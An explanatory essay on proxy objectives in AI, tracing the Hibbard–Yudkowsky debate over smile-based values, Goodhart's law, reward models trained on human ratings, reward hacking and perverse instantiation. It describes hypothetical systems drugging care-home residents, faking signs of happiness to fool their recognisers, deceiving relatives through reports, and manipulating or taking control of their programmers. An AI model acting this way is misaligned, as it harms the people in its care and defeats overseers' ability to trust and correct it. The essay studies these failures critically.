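# Proxy objectives: why maximising the signs of happiness does not produce happiness

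## What is a proxy objective, and why are happy faces the usual example?

A proxy objective is something measurable that designers tell a machine to pursue because they cannot write down or measure what they actually want, which is called the intended objective. In the best-known example, the intended objective is people's wellbeing, meaning how well their lives go for them, and the proxy is some sign of happiness, usually a smile. A machine could become very good at producing the sign while leaving people no better off, or worse off.

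The example goes back to Bill Hibbard's *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), a column in the magazine *Computer Graphics*. Hibbard, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, expected intelligent machines within about a century and much more intelligent ones soon after. To help people live safely alongside them, he proposed that engineers first build "relatively simple machines" that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language, then hard-wire what those machines learned into more complex ones as innate values. People's happiness would reinforce whatever the machine had just done, and their unhappiness would discourage it. Hibbard hoped this would lead the machines to love people, by which he meant wanting them to be happy and to prosper.

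This looked reasonable partly because of the familiar alternative he was arguing against, Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, a short list of rules forbidding a robot to harm people or disobey them. Hibbard thought any such list would fail, since laws are ambiguous and applying them takes judgement, and he disliked the prospect of "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". Learning always needs some set of values to reinforce behaviour, as food and pain do in animals, so he proposed choosing those values well and letting the machine learn the rest. A year later, *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines* added an argument from democracy, which trusts people to be the best judges of their own interests. A machine guided by whether people are happy leaves that judgement to them. Hibbard also wanted the machines to predict future happiness, so that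 they would weigh people's long-term happiness against immediate gratification, and he wrote that recognising happiness "should not be difficult".

He warned that a machine that maximised average human happiness might have its behaviour reinforced when unhappy people died, because their deaths raise the average. His model was instead a mother who values each of her children and puts her energy into whichever one needs it. He gave much less attention to whether a happy face reflects real happiness, and his critics focused on that. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, objected that the machine might cover the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces, and he criticised the proposal in detail in *Magical Categories*.

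Yudkowsky's *Happiness maximizer*, a short reference entry, describes an early proposal to train AIs on pictures of people with smiling faces and to use the pictures as reinforcers. This is a little unfair to Hibbard, because it leaves out voices, body language and the living people his machines were supposed to watch. The shorter version probably stuck because any reader can tell a photograph of a smile from a happy person, so the failure needs no explaining. Hibbard's full proposal has the same problem, since a cheerful voice is also only a sign of happiness.

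### From wellbeing to a number

Several stand-ins lie between what Hibbard wanted and what his machine would compute:

1. Wellbeing: how well a person's life goes for that person.
2. The feeling of happiness.
3. The outward signs of that feeling, such as a smile, a laugh, an easy posture, or the words "I'm happy".
4. Depictions of those signs: images, recordings, text or signals that show happiness, whether or not anyone is happy.
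5. The number that a recogniser outputs when it processes a depiction.

(Even a machine in the same room as a smiling person works from a depiction. What reaches it is an array of pixels from a camera.)

In ordinary life all five tend to change together. Suppose a care home installs a system with cameras in the lounge, a recogniser that gives each video frame a happiness score from 0 to 100, and control over the menu, the music, the screens and the medicine cabinet. If the system serves a better lunch, the residents' lives go slightly better, they feel it, they smile, the video shows the smiles, and the score rises.

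The same system could raise any one of the five without raising the one above it. It could add a faint speckle to the video, so that the recogniser outputs 98 for a frame in which no human viewer would find a smile. It could play footage of laughing strangers on a screen facing the camera, which would add depictions of smiles without making anyone in the room smile. It could also produce real smiles without the feeling. In an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, retold in an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a machine with the goal of making people smile paralyses their facial muscles into permanent smiles. Or the system could put a euphoric drug in the tea. The residents would then feel happy, even one whose infection went untreated and whose daughter stopped visiting. People have long disputed whether wellbeing is anything more than feeling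 happy, but few would want their own mother to live like this.

The better lunch is the only one of these the designers had in mind. Whether the system finds the others depends on what it can control and how widely it searches.

### Why use a proxy at all?

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, explained why telling a machine to pursue happiness itself, instead of smiles, is harder than it sounds. He imagined a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness. The programmer needs to write code for a utility function, a rule that gives every possible state of the world a value in proportion to the happiness it contains. No programming language has "happiness" among its primitives, the elementary terms it supplies, so the programmer must define it. Defining it with other abstract terms, such as enjoyment or human nature, is not enough, because those need definitions too. The definitions must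 eventually end in mathematical operators and the addresses of memory registers. Bostrom used happiness only as a concrete example, and he thought justice or freedom would raise similar issues.

Not everyone accepts this. *Superintelligence 20*, an online reading guide to the book, quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who was reminded of 1960s arguments that a device that only manipulates registers could never produce anything as complicated as intelligence. Davis has a point, because machines now recognise cats well even though nobody ever wrote a satisfactory definition of "cat" in code. Programmers let the machines learn from examples instead, and Hibbard's recogniser was going to learn the same way.

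A narrower version of Bostrom's argument still holds. Learning changes where the definition comes from, but the machine must still be steered by a quantity it can compute from its data. Those data are photographs, recordings, clicks and ratings, which are all well below wellbeing on the list above. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the problem in current systems, gives much the same reason why developers today reduce a complicated human intention to a simple evaluator and train against it. People's true preferences are expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe, and properties like truthfulness and safety are hard to define with a simple algorithm.

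*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a single score can still rank outcomes well for a particular task. Problems arise only when the score omits something important or measures it wrongly, and the optimiser is capable of exploiting the error. For example, a test suite that checks only some of a program's requirements is still useful to a programmer who cares about all of them.

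### Rewards and human ratings

A reward is a number that a system receives for its behaviour and is trained to increase. The designers of a chess program can compute it exactly, for example 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. No such formula exists for the helpfulness of a chatbot's answers, so developers commonly train the chatbot on human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

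*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the procedure. A language model writes two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one. After collecting many such choices, the developers fit a reward model, a second network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer and expresses the prediction as a score. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the scores to the choices like this, where r(A) and r(B) are the scores of answers A and B:

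P(a person picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two answers have equal scores, people should be equally likely to pick either. If A scores one point higher, people should pick it about 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting the network until its scores account for people's actual choices. Once fitted, the reward model can grade millions of answers that no person has read. The developers then tune the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so.

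Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, described the arrangement as a model of human preferences that acts as a reward function, and complained that developers had published very little about how well such models work. The arrangement closely resembles Hibbard's plan. In both, simple machines learn from people which outcomes please them, and what they learn then shapes a more capable machine. The sign is now a choice between two texts instead of a smile, but it is still an outward sign, because a rater can prefer an answer that flatters her or merely sounds right.

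How much this matters depends on optimisation pressure, which is how hard a system searches for a higher score, or how strongly its training selects for one. Suppose that one answer in a thousand contains a flaw that the reward model wrongly scores as excellent. A single answer picked at random will almost never have the flaw, but if someone generates a thousand answers and keeps the one with the highest score, there is about a 63% chance that at least one is flawed, and a flawed answer may well be the one they keep. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* uses the term amplification for this effect, in which errors that are rare in the original model can become common once selection favours them.

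Researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns a high reward in a way that defeats its designers' purpose in setting that reward. The system doesn't need to intend to cheat. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), reviewing earlier work, describes the gap between proxy and true quality as a property of the proxy, whatever the optimiser intends, and reports that the gap widens as optimisation pressure grows. In the care home, the footage of laughing strangers would be reward hacking even if the system had found the trick by trial and error.

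### Goodhart's law

Proxy objectives cause the same problems in human institutions. Schools, for example, use test scores as a proxy for education. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, lists what people might want from education, including satisfaction with life, fitness for the job market, intellectual curiosity and informed citizens. These goals are hard to measure and often conflict with one another. Grades are easy to collect but track the long-term goals poorly. In another of his examples, a teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more, and announces that part of the grade will depend on how many questions they ask. The students then ask more questions, including ones that get in the way of learning.

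Governments and journalists likewise use gross domestic product, the market value of what a country produces, as a proxy for its people's welfare. GDP includes the work of rebuilding houses after a flood but not a parent's unpaid care for a child. The LSE's publication list, *Goodhart, Charles*, includes a 2024 piece by the economist Charles Goodhart and David Goodhart on how GDP has lost its usefulness.

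The general problem is called Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who noticed it in monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began to set targets for the money supply, and each country chose the measure of money that had until then shown the steadiest relationship with incomes and prices. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, most dramatically for the measures chosen as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he describes this as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

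The sentence most people know, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," came later. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote it in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article about the auditing of British universities, following a similar phrase by Keith Hoskin from the year before.

The two wordings make different claims. Goodhart was talking about a relationship between two quantities, which may fail when a policy changes the conditions under which someone observed it. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, illustrates this with wedding rings. Sales of rings might predict births a year or so later, and the correlation would be real, but a government that restricted sales to slow population growth would be disappointed, because people can marry without a ring and have children without marrying. Strathern's sentence drops the second quantity and suggests that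 all targets are self-defeating. That is too strong, as Davies argues in *goodhart as epistemologist*. A thermostat both measures and targets the temperature of a room, and the temperature remains an excellent measure of what the thermostat is there to control. The number of smallpox infections was a good target for eliminating the disease. Davies reads Goodhart's law as a claim about proxies for the hidden state of a complex system, and its practical lesson, on this reading, is to target what one cares about.

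Writers on AI usually restore the second quantity, the value that the proxy stands for. *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, for instance, states the law as the claim that a proxy for some value stops being a good proxy once it becomes the target of optimisation pressure. Smiles fit this description well. People have observed that smiles go with happiness in a world where the easiest way to make someone smile is usually to please them. A machine with other ways of getting smiles changes that condition, and Davies's remedy is hard to apply because no instrument measures happiness as directly as a thermometer measures temperature.

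## Why might a machine trained on smiles accept pictures of smiles?

Yudkowsky's example of a galaxy of smiley faces was originally about mannequins. In May 2003 he and Hibbard argued on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent machines, about whether a machine could safely take its values from the happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003) quotes Yudkowsky's objection and answers it. Yudkowsky had written that such a machine would be satisfied by a euphoric drug, which he called euphoride, or by "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The design would appear to work as long as the machine lacked the physical means to replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose a fight with them.

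The drug and the mannequins are different problems that depend on different premises, although the 2003 message treats them as one. A drugged person is a real person with a real smile. A mannequin meets the machine's objective only if the category it has learned, "smiling human being", is loose enough to include mannequins. Yudkowsky later separated the two problems.

Hibbard replied that an intelligent machine would build a model of the world in which human happiness goes with family, food, freedom and friends, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction. He gave the example that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice pleases him, yet he has never considered giving her drugs or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. He also complained that Yudkowsky's argument would count against any values defined by something observable. He was right, but the argument still applies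 to his proposal, because a machine might be able to fake every observable sign of happiness.

The smiley-face example appeared three years later, in a draft chapter that Yudkowsky (2006) wrote for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book Bostrom was co-editing. Yudkowsky imagined someone training a neural network to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones, and asked whether the network would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same category as a smiling person. If it would, and a superintelligent machine took its values from that network, would the machine tile the galaxy with molecular smiley faces?

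### Telling images apart and sorting them

Hibbard (2006) objected to the draft chapter in *Re: Two draft papers*, complaining that it illustrated his idea with a crude neural network he had never proposed using and criticised a design he had since replaced. His main objection was that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, engineers could build recognisers more accurate than any human, and no such recogniser would be fooled by a smiley face. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) added that even simple networks can learn to tell tiny smiley faces from human faces, and accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining a machine clever enough to run the galaxy but too stupid to see the difference.

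Yudkowsky (2006), writing under the same email heading a week later, agreed that the machine could tell the two apart. Different images are different strings of 1s and 0s, and any computer can check whether two strings match. Sorting images into "smile" and "not a smile" is a different task, because no bit in an image file marks it as a positive example. A photograph of a smile is a positive example only relative to some category, and somebody has to supply that category.

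His illustration uses two sets of images. An early version appears in that email, and the better-known one is in *Magical Categories*, where Yudkowsky gave the machine eleven labelled training images: three smiles, marked positive, and four frowns, two cats, a boat and a car, all marked negative. The machine then becomes superintelligent and meets eleven new images, including galaxies, nanofactories (machines that build things molecule by molecule) and two molecular smiley faces. At least two sortings agree with everything it has learned:

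| Images | Number | Sorting A: smiling people | Sorting B: anything smile-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: smiles | 3 | yes | yes |
| Training: frowns | 4 | no | no |
| Training: cats, boat, car | 4 | no | no |
| New: smile | 1 | yes | yes |
| New: frowns, cats | 4 | no | no |
| New: galaxies, nanofactories | 4 | no | no |
| New: molecular smiley faces | 2 | no | yes |

Training works by correcting errors. A machine using sorting A makes no errors on the eleven training images, and neither does a machine using sorting B, so training doesn't change either one. They give different answers only on the last row, which wasn't in the training data. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the same examples fit many rules and can't determine which one the machine learns.

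Well-chosen examples do reduce the number of rules that fit the data. In the 2006 version of the puzzle, the negative examples were dogs, cats, boats and a car, so a machine that accepted any human face would also have made no errors. Adding frowns rules this out. Similarly, a few drawn smileys marked "not a smile" would rule out sorting B, or at least its crudest form, and Hibbard was right that this particular mistake is easy to fix.

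Yudkowsky worried about the cases nobody thinks to include in the training data. It seems obvious to a person that a molecular smiley face isn't a smile, because the person knows it isn't what they want the machine to produce. Someone sorting paintings for a gallery would probably say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, though she is a painting. People count pictures of smiles as smiles for some purposes and not for others, and the training photographs don't show which purpose is intended.

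He also gave a more serious example. Suppose a machine learns "alive" and "dead" from pictures of people in ancient Greece. It could not determine from those pictures whether switching off life support for Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose case divided the country, would be killing. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so whoever labelled the pictures never had to weigh the considerations that matter in her case, and the labels do not reflect them.

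### How many sortings fit?

The number of possible sortings is very large, even for tiny images. If each pixel is either black or white, there are 2^4 = 16 possible pictures of two pixels by two. A sorting accepts or rejects each of the 16, so there are 2^16 = 65,536 sortings. Each time a teacher labels a new picture, that rules out half of the remaining sortings. After eleven labels, 2^5 = 32 are left, and for any one of the five unlabelled pictures, 16 of those sortings accept it and 16 reject it.

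LessWrong's *Superexponential conceptspace* gives the general formula. If things can have or lack each of n properties, there are 2^n kinds of thing and 2^(2^n) ways to sort those kinds into two groups. An image of 256 by 256 black-or-white pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65536 possible images, a number 19,729 digits long, and 2^(2^65536) ways to sort them. A million labelled photographs would reduce the exponent by a million, which is negligible. As in the small case, exactly half of the remaining sortings would accept any given unlabelled image.

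This proves that labels alone never determine how to classify an unlabelled case. *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* points out that a learner with no preference among the ways of sorting the examples would have to see every possible example to learn the category.

This doesn't prove that a real machine is likely to get smiles wrong. If learners picked at random from the sortings that fit the training photographs, they would do no better than a coin toss on each new photograph, and face recognition would be impossible. Real learners have built-in preferences, known as inductive bias, which rule out nearly all the sortings before training starts. A typical preference is for rules that give the same answer when the image shifts slightly to the left. Yudkowsky never denied this. In the version of his essay at Read the Sequences, a website that collects his writing, he describes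 learning as "nearly all inductive bias".

The huge number of possible sortings has little bearing on the choice between A and B, because almost all of the 2^(2^65536) are patternless lists of accepted and rejected images, which no practical learner would consider. A and B are both simple rules, so a bias that excludes the lists may well keep both. It might even favour B, since "two dots above an upturned curve" is a simpler rule than any that picks out living people. Which rule a machine learns depends on the machine, and can be found by examining which images real recognisers score highest, as researchers have since done.

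### The tank detector that learned the weather

Yudkowsky introduced the problem with a story. The US Army wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers collected 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, trained the network on half of each, and tested it on the rest. It got every one right. The Pentagon then ran its own tests, and the network did no better than chance. The photographers had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

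The researchers held back half their photographs for testing, which was careful practice. The test succeeded, but it couldn't reveal the flaw in the training photographs because the test photographs had the same flaw.

The tank story probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back to 1992, none with a primary source, and they differ on nearly every detail. The tanks appear on cloudy days in some and sunny days in others. In one version, the network learned the angle of the shadows because the tanks were photographed in the morning and the empty range after lunch. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that someone had developed two rolls of film differently. The essay traces the story to the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who probably asked at a conference in the 1960s whether a tank-detecting network might have learned a difference of this kind instead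 of the tanks. The closest real project, at the company Philco-Ford in 1962–63, seems to have gone well, and its engineers were already planning to correct for differences in brightness.

The example usually given instead is also unreliable. In it, a network that was supposed to tell wolves from dogs learned to look for snow. But researchers had deliberately trained a bad classifier to see whether people could spot its flaw.

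Yudkowsky admitted in 2008 that the tank story might not be true, and in a 2012 version of his chapter he noted that he couldn't find a first-hand report. Colin Allen, in a commentary published with that version, remembered hearing the story more than 25 years earlier and thought that repeating it "hardly enlightens". The story is no evidence of how often networks go wrong in this way, but the logic of the two sortings doesn't depend on it, and learners do pick up accidental patterns in their training data.

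Yudkowsky makes better use of the tank story in his email of 12 June 2006, where he reverses it. The researchers now want a weather detector. They use the same photographs and labels with a slightly different learning algorithm, and are dismayed to find that the "stupid" network has learned to detect tanks. The network fits its labels perfectly in both stories, so calling it stupid only describes how far the result is from what the researchers had in mind. This is why Yudkowsky (2006), in his first reply to Hibbard, said that a network the size of a galaxy could have made the same mistake.

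The imaginary tank detector failed on ordinary photographs, so the Pentagon noticed at once, but a smile recogniser using sorting B would do well on them, because nearly everything smile-shaped in them is a smile. It would fail on objects that hardly exist until a machine searching for a higher score makes them. Yudkowsky argued that nobody would have labelled those objects while the machine was weak, because it couldn't yet produce them. Once it could, people's frowns would be "outweighed by a vast number of tiny molecular smileyfaces".

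### Real smiles without happiness

Yudkowsky thought Hibbard's plan would fail even if the machine learned to recognise smiles on every human face exactly as Hibbard wanted. While the machine was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so the plan would seem to work. Once it was powerful enough, it would "rip off your face, wire it into a permanent smile", and start making copies.

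This is a nastier form of the drug example from the 2003 message. The problem arises because smiles have causes other than happiness, even though every smile the machine counts is one that a human judge would also call a smile. In the care home, the system could have a flawless recogniser and still find that putting a drug in the tea raises the score more easily than serving a better lunch.

Bostrom called this problem perverse instantiation, meaning that a machine satisfies the stated criteria of its goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who set it. He worked through a series of attempts to repair the goal, and the IEET essay that retells the frozen smiles example covers three of his versions.

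The first goal is simply to make people smile, which the machine achieves by freezing their faces. The programmers had expected it to tell jokes, but jokes take effort and don't always work, and the goal doesn't penalise paralysis.

The programmers then tell the machine to make people smile without directly interfering with their facial muscles, so it stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles. The new instruction forbids one way of causing a smile but allows any that starts earlier in the chain of causes. The programmers could forbid brain stimulation too, but they can only forbid methods they have thought of. People overlook many methods because they would never consider using them, while a machine searching for whatever works does not rule those methods out.

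The last version drops smiles and tells the machine to make people happy. This is an improvement because frozen faces no longer count, but the machine instead implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of people's brains and leaves them switched on. If happiness is just a pleasant feeling, the machine has followed its instructions exactly, and the programmers have learned that they wanted something else. Otherwise, they still have to define happiness.

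A reader commenting on *Superintelligence 12*, another part of the online guide to Bostrom's book, thought one general clause could replace all these repairs. The machine would have to make ten paperclips and then stop, without killing anyone or otherwise preventing the world from going on as usual. The reader argued that any perverse way of making the paperclips would break this clause, and asked why a machine that couldn't understand it would understand "make ten paperclips". But a program can count paperclips much more easily than it can measure whether the world is going on as usual. The clause covers everything because it is vague, and someone would have to turn it into a quantity before a machine could be trained on it.

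Giving the machine an example doesn't avoid the problem either. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, considers scanning a paperclip and telling the machine to maximise things like it. That instruction doesn't specify whether the likeness should include the paperclip's history or the dust on its surface. A programmer who showed the machine a photograph of a contented grandmother would have the same kind of problem.

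Wolf-Brenner, in *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions*, disputes the concept of perverse instantiation. The instruction "Make us smile" doesn't specify what counts as a smile, whether to maximise the number, length or intensity of smiles, or who "us" is, so a machine might produce a lot of smiling corpses. He compares it to asking someone for a sandwich without mentioning that you are a vegetarian. If it comes with ham, you can't fairly accuse the sandwich-maker of violating your intentions. He also points out that people use AI because it finds solutions they didn't intend. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo stunned the champion Lee Sedol with a move that no human player was likely to make and that its designers had not expected, which raises the question of whether that move was a perverse instantiation too.

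He is right about the blame, and right that "violates the programmers' intentions" is too loose a test. But although both results are surprising, AlphaGo's strange move helped it win at Go, which is what its designers wanted. Whoever asked for smiles presumably wanted people to be happy, and paralysing their faces defeats that purpose. It also matters little to the people with paralysed faces whether the machine misbehaved or the programmers gave it a bad instruction.

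### Asking people whether they agree

Hibbard had already changed his design by the time of the 2006 argument. His 2004 paper *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* proposed two learning processes that run together. One learns to recognise humans and their happiness, and people reinforce it by agreeing with its judgements. The other learns how to act, and its reinforcement is the happiness that the first process recognises. He now thought that hard-wiring the recogniser, as in his 2001 plan, was unsafe in a changing world, especially one that intelligent machines were changing. He had earlier worried that a machine would gain when unhappy people died, so he suggested counting the dead as maximally unhappy.

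The new design deals with some of the failures above. If the care home's system played footage of laughing strangers to its own camera and reported a lounge full of happy residents, the staff would disagree, and the recogniser would learn to ignore the screen. Their continuing corrections can supply examples that nobody thought of in advance.

Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between the two designs. A machine also has to recognise agreement, and could counterfeit it. In June 2006 he imagined molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" in place of the smiley faces. Two years later he imagined a horde of things that resembled programmers by the machine's standards, saying "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, which are easy to make.

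Hibbard (2006), in the last of his emails that June, replied that people constantly rely on shared classifications to understand one another. He argued that a machine rewarded for agreeing with people would learn to classify as they do wherever they broadly agree, and hardly anyone would say that a molecular smiley face is a human being. He agreed with Yudkowsky that "classify in the same way humans do" was better wording than "recognize as accurately as any human". He said he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from his 2001 paper. He thought the newer design was more likely to produce a friendly machine, and he hoped for little more than that because he didn't believe anyone could prove a machine would stay friendly forever.

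Hibbard's reply works as long as the agreement comes from people, which his design doesn't guarantee. In the 2004 paper, agreement comes from the "currently recognized set of humans", and the machine does the recognising. If it wrongly counts one talking doll as a person, the doll's responses help determine what counts as a person and what counts as happy. Correction would probably remove the error if there were only a few dolls among billions of people, but the error could grow if the machine can manufacture dolls and gains from their approval. Yudkowsky was too quick to say that nothing relevant had changed, because the new design can recover from early mistakes that would have been permanent in the old one. But it still has no protection against a machine that learns to produce the agreement itself.

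### What each objection assumes

The smiley-face objection holds only if the recogniser is wrong somewhere. The training examples must leave out some kind of counterfeit, and the learner's built-in biases must lead it to classify that counterfeit differently than people would. The machine must also be able to make the counterfeit more easily than it can please people, and search widely enough to find it. Correction must also fail, either because engineers have made the recogniser permanent or because the machine can drown out or imitate the people correcting it. Better examples and better learners weaken the objection, and anyone with a trained recogniser can test part of it by looking for images that the recogniser wrongly accepts.

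The frozen-smile objection applies even if the recogniser is perfect. It depends on the assumption that something other than happiness can cause a smile, which is plainly true, and that the machine can bring about that other cause more easily than it can make people happy. It also depends on nothing else in the machine's goal counting heavily enough against doing so. More photographs would not help, because they would all be correctly labelled smiles. Bostrom's electrode example depends on a further assumption, that a life of constant artificial pleasure is not a good life. Most people share it, but someone who thinks wellbeing is only pleasure would have to say that the machine had succeeded.

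## Would a more intelligent machine know the difference?

In 2006, Hibbard accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself with the galaxy of smiley faces, arguing that a machine able to rebuild a galaxy could surely tell a drawing from a person. He added that face-recognition systems were already good at picking out particular people in surveillance video.

In the same reply, Hibbard described reinforcement learning as separating an AI's motives from its means of achieving them. This is a good description, but it undermines his charge of contradiction, because a machine can have one brilliant part and one crude part. In his 2001 plan, the recogniser supplied the motives and a more complex machine supplied the means. Suppose the care home's system has a brilliant planner and a mediocre recogniser, which scores residents enjoying their lunch at 71 and footage of laughing strangers at 96. The planner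 correctly infers that nobody in the lounge is laughing, but it still plays the footage because it is designed to raise the score.

The objection now rests only on a prediction that engineers who could build such a planner would not attach it to such a poor recogniser. They might not, but that depends on their care and skill, not on the planner's intelligence.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, made a similar point in the comments under *Magical Categories*. He thought a superintelligent machine would form deep abstractions and would not confuse smiling faces with happiness. Yudkowsky agreed that deep abstractions matter but replied, much as he had to Hibbard, that no single one is the correct way to classify a thing. An apple, for example, can be classified as a red object, a product of evolution or an economic resource.

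His best answer used Legg's own point against him. Hibbard's machine gets its reinforcement from smiling faces, so if it never confuses them with happiness, it will keep pursuing the faces while knowing they are not happiness.

Yudkowsky also asked why such a machine would study human morality at all. A machine that has to live among people for a while needs to predict what they will approve of, and it can also win their approval with bribes and lies. It would work out what the daughter of a care-home resident will believe when she reads the weekly report, and whether she will complain. It would have no reason to work out what she would want if she knew what was in the tea, because she doesn't know, so the answer doesn't affect what she does. Yudkowsky conceded that the step from an accurate model of people's moral reactions to what they would endorse on reflection might be short, but something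 in the machine's design has to make it take that step.

### Would it check with people first?

A machine unsure of what people meant could ask them. Richard Loosemore built an argument around this in his 2014 paper *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*. The nanny is an AI that its makers programmed to make people happy, and it puts everyone on a dopamine drip while they scream in protest. If a human proposed this, most people would think it a sign of insanity, so Loosemore questioned why anyone would call the machine intelligent.

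Loosemore was criticising the idea of a machine that claims to be carefully pursuing human happiness while it forces on people something they plainly do not want. He did not object to people choosing artificial pleasure for themselves. Such a machine knows that its reasoning can go wrong and that programmers make mistakes, and the screaming is overwhelming evidence that this plan came from a mistake. To go ahead anyway, the machine must treat its own conclusions as always correct, which contradicts what it knows about itself. Loosemore called this assumption the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, the version of the essay he posted online, predicts that the machine would notice the inconsistency and modify itself to become more stable and probably safer.

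Yudkowsky suggested that a machine ordered to consult its programmers might rewire their brains so that they said yes. Loosemore asked why a machine that checks before it acts would not check before the rewiring. This objection is fair, since rewiring someone's brain is also an action. One commenter replied that the machine could obey the rule by asking about something that sounds harmless. It might ask to build many tiny machines "to increase happiness", which the programmers would probably allow, and then use the tiny machines to take control of the programmers.

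In this dispute, "mistake" can mean the programmers' error in specifying the goal or the machine's error in pursuing it. The residents' screams are strong evidence that the programmers specified the wrong goal, but not that the drip will fail to raise the score. A machine built only to raise the score could recognise the programmers' error and still have no reason to correct it. Loosemore's conclusion follows if the machine's goal already includes doing what its programmers meant. He could reasonably assume some of this, because he was discussing machines whose makers had tried to build it in, but the hard part is making that attempt succeed.

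Another commenter, who worked on numerical optimisation, described how the mathematician George Dantzig once had a computer design him a weight-loss diet. It included 500 gallons of vinegar. The diet was a perfect solution to the problem as Dantzig had written it down, and his wife Anne could laugh it off because the computer had only produced a recipe. The commenter worried about systems that carry out their plans faster than anyone can read them. Checking with people protects them only if the system does so before it acts and honestly describes what it will do.

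A reader of Loosemore's essay replied more broadly that the disaster stories are only illustrations, and ruling out one leaves all the others. But Loosemore had a general remedy in mind, a design in which the machine's behaviour depends on a very large number of weak constraints acting together, so that no single faulty definition can determine it. Even the commenter who told the vinegar story agreed that concepts built this way should be more robust.

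### The crude version of the plan

Jacob Cannell, debating on the forum LessWrong, called the machine trained on smiling faces a superficial strawman of Hibbard's fuller plan. He also separated two things that people mean by a machine learning human values. An advanced machine may learn them as part of its general picture of the world, as it learns geology, but this does not make it act on them. Or engineers may train a model to recognise human happiness before the machine reaches human intelligence, and install that model as the machine's goal. Hibbard proposed the second. The standard reply, that the machine will know what people want but won't care, is about the first, so it does not address his proposal.

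Cannell is right about what Yudkowsky argued in 2008. *Magical Categories* states that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication", meaning that it is hard to convey the boundaries of a category like "good" through training examples. That is a claim about what a network can learn from data, and networks have since learned far more from data than most people expected. Cannell thought a trained network might now learn a reasonable stand-in for what people want, though he didn't expect Hibbard's plan to work as stated.

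His opponent in the debate replied that intelligence makes the problem worse. Training rewards the recogniser for predicting the labels that people gave, including the wrong ones. Suppose someone labelling video from the care home watches each clip for 15 seconds and marks a resident with a fixed, polite smile as happy. A weak recogniser may miss this habit. A stronger one will learn it, because predicting who looks happy to a person in a hurry matches the labels better than predicting who is happy. A machine that maximises this recogniser's score is then rewarded for making residents look happy to a hurried observer, whether or not they are.

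### Two ways to miss the goal

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has described two failures that look identical during training. The care home can illustrate both. For a year, the system serves good lunches, plays the residents' favourite music and calls a nurse when somebody looks unwell.

In one version, the system does pursue something close to the residents' happiness, but it counts sedated contentment as the best state a resident can be in. Nobody notices this while the system has no access to sedatives. When it gets the key to the medicine cabinet, it sedates the residents, and they spend their days smiling vaguely at the wall.

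In the other version, the system never had happiness as a goal. It acquired several separate drives, such as keeping the lounge quiet, keeping complaints down and keeping its own cameras running, which happened to produce good care under the conditions of that first year. When the system gains more power, these drives no longer produce good care, because the surest way to get a quiet lounge and no complaints is to have no residents. The system starts arranging transfers to other homes.

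These need different remedies. If the system has the wrong idea of happiness, its designers have to correct the idea, including for situations that don't arise until the system is much more powerful. More varied examples would help, and so would asking people about strange cases. None of this would do anything for the system with the handful of drives, because no part of it uses an idea of happiness to choose what to do. Its designers would have to find out how to make a single chosen goal govern its behaviour in the first place, and how to tell that they had succeeded. Soares worries that people who run the two together will dismiss both, on the grounds that a cleverer machine would understand happiness better. (He does not think the two exhaust the possibilities, and one system could suffer from both.)

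One of Yudkowsky's defenders argued that a machine's understanding can improve while its goals stay wrong, because reality "bites back" at false beliefs. A machine with a mistaken view of human psychology will make bad predictions about people, and the faults in its reasoning will probably spoil its other predictions too, so almost any training will correct those faults. But not caring about human welfare does not make a machine any worse at predicting the economy, so training it to predict the economy would not correct its goals.

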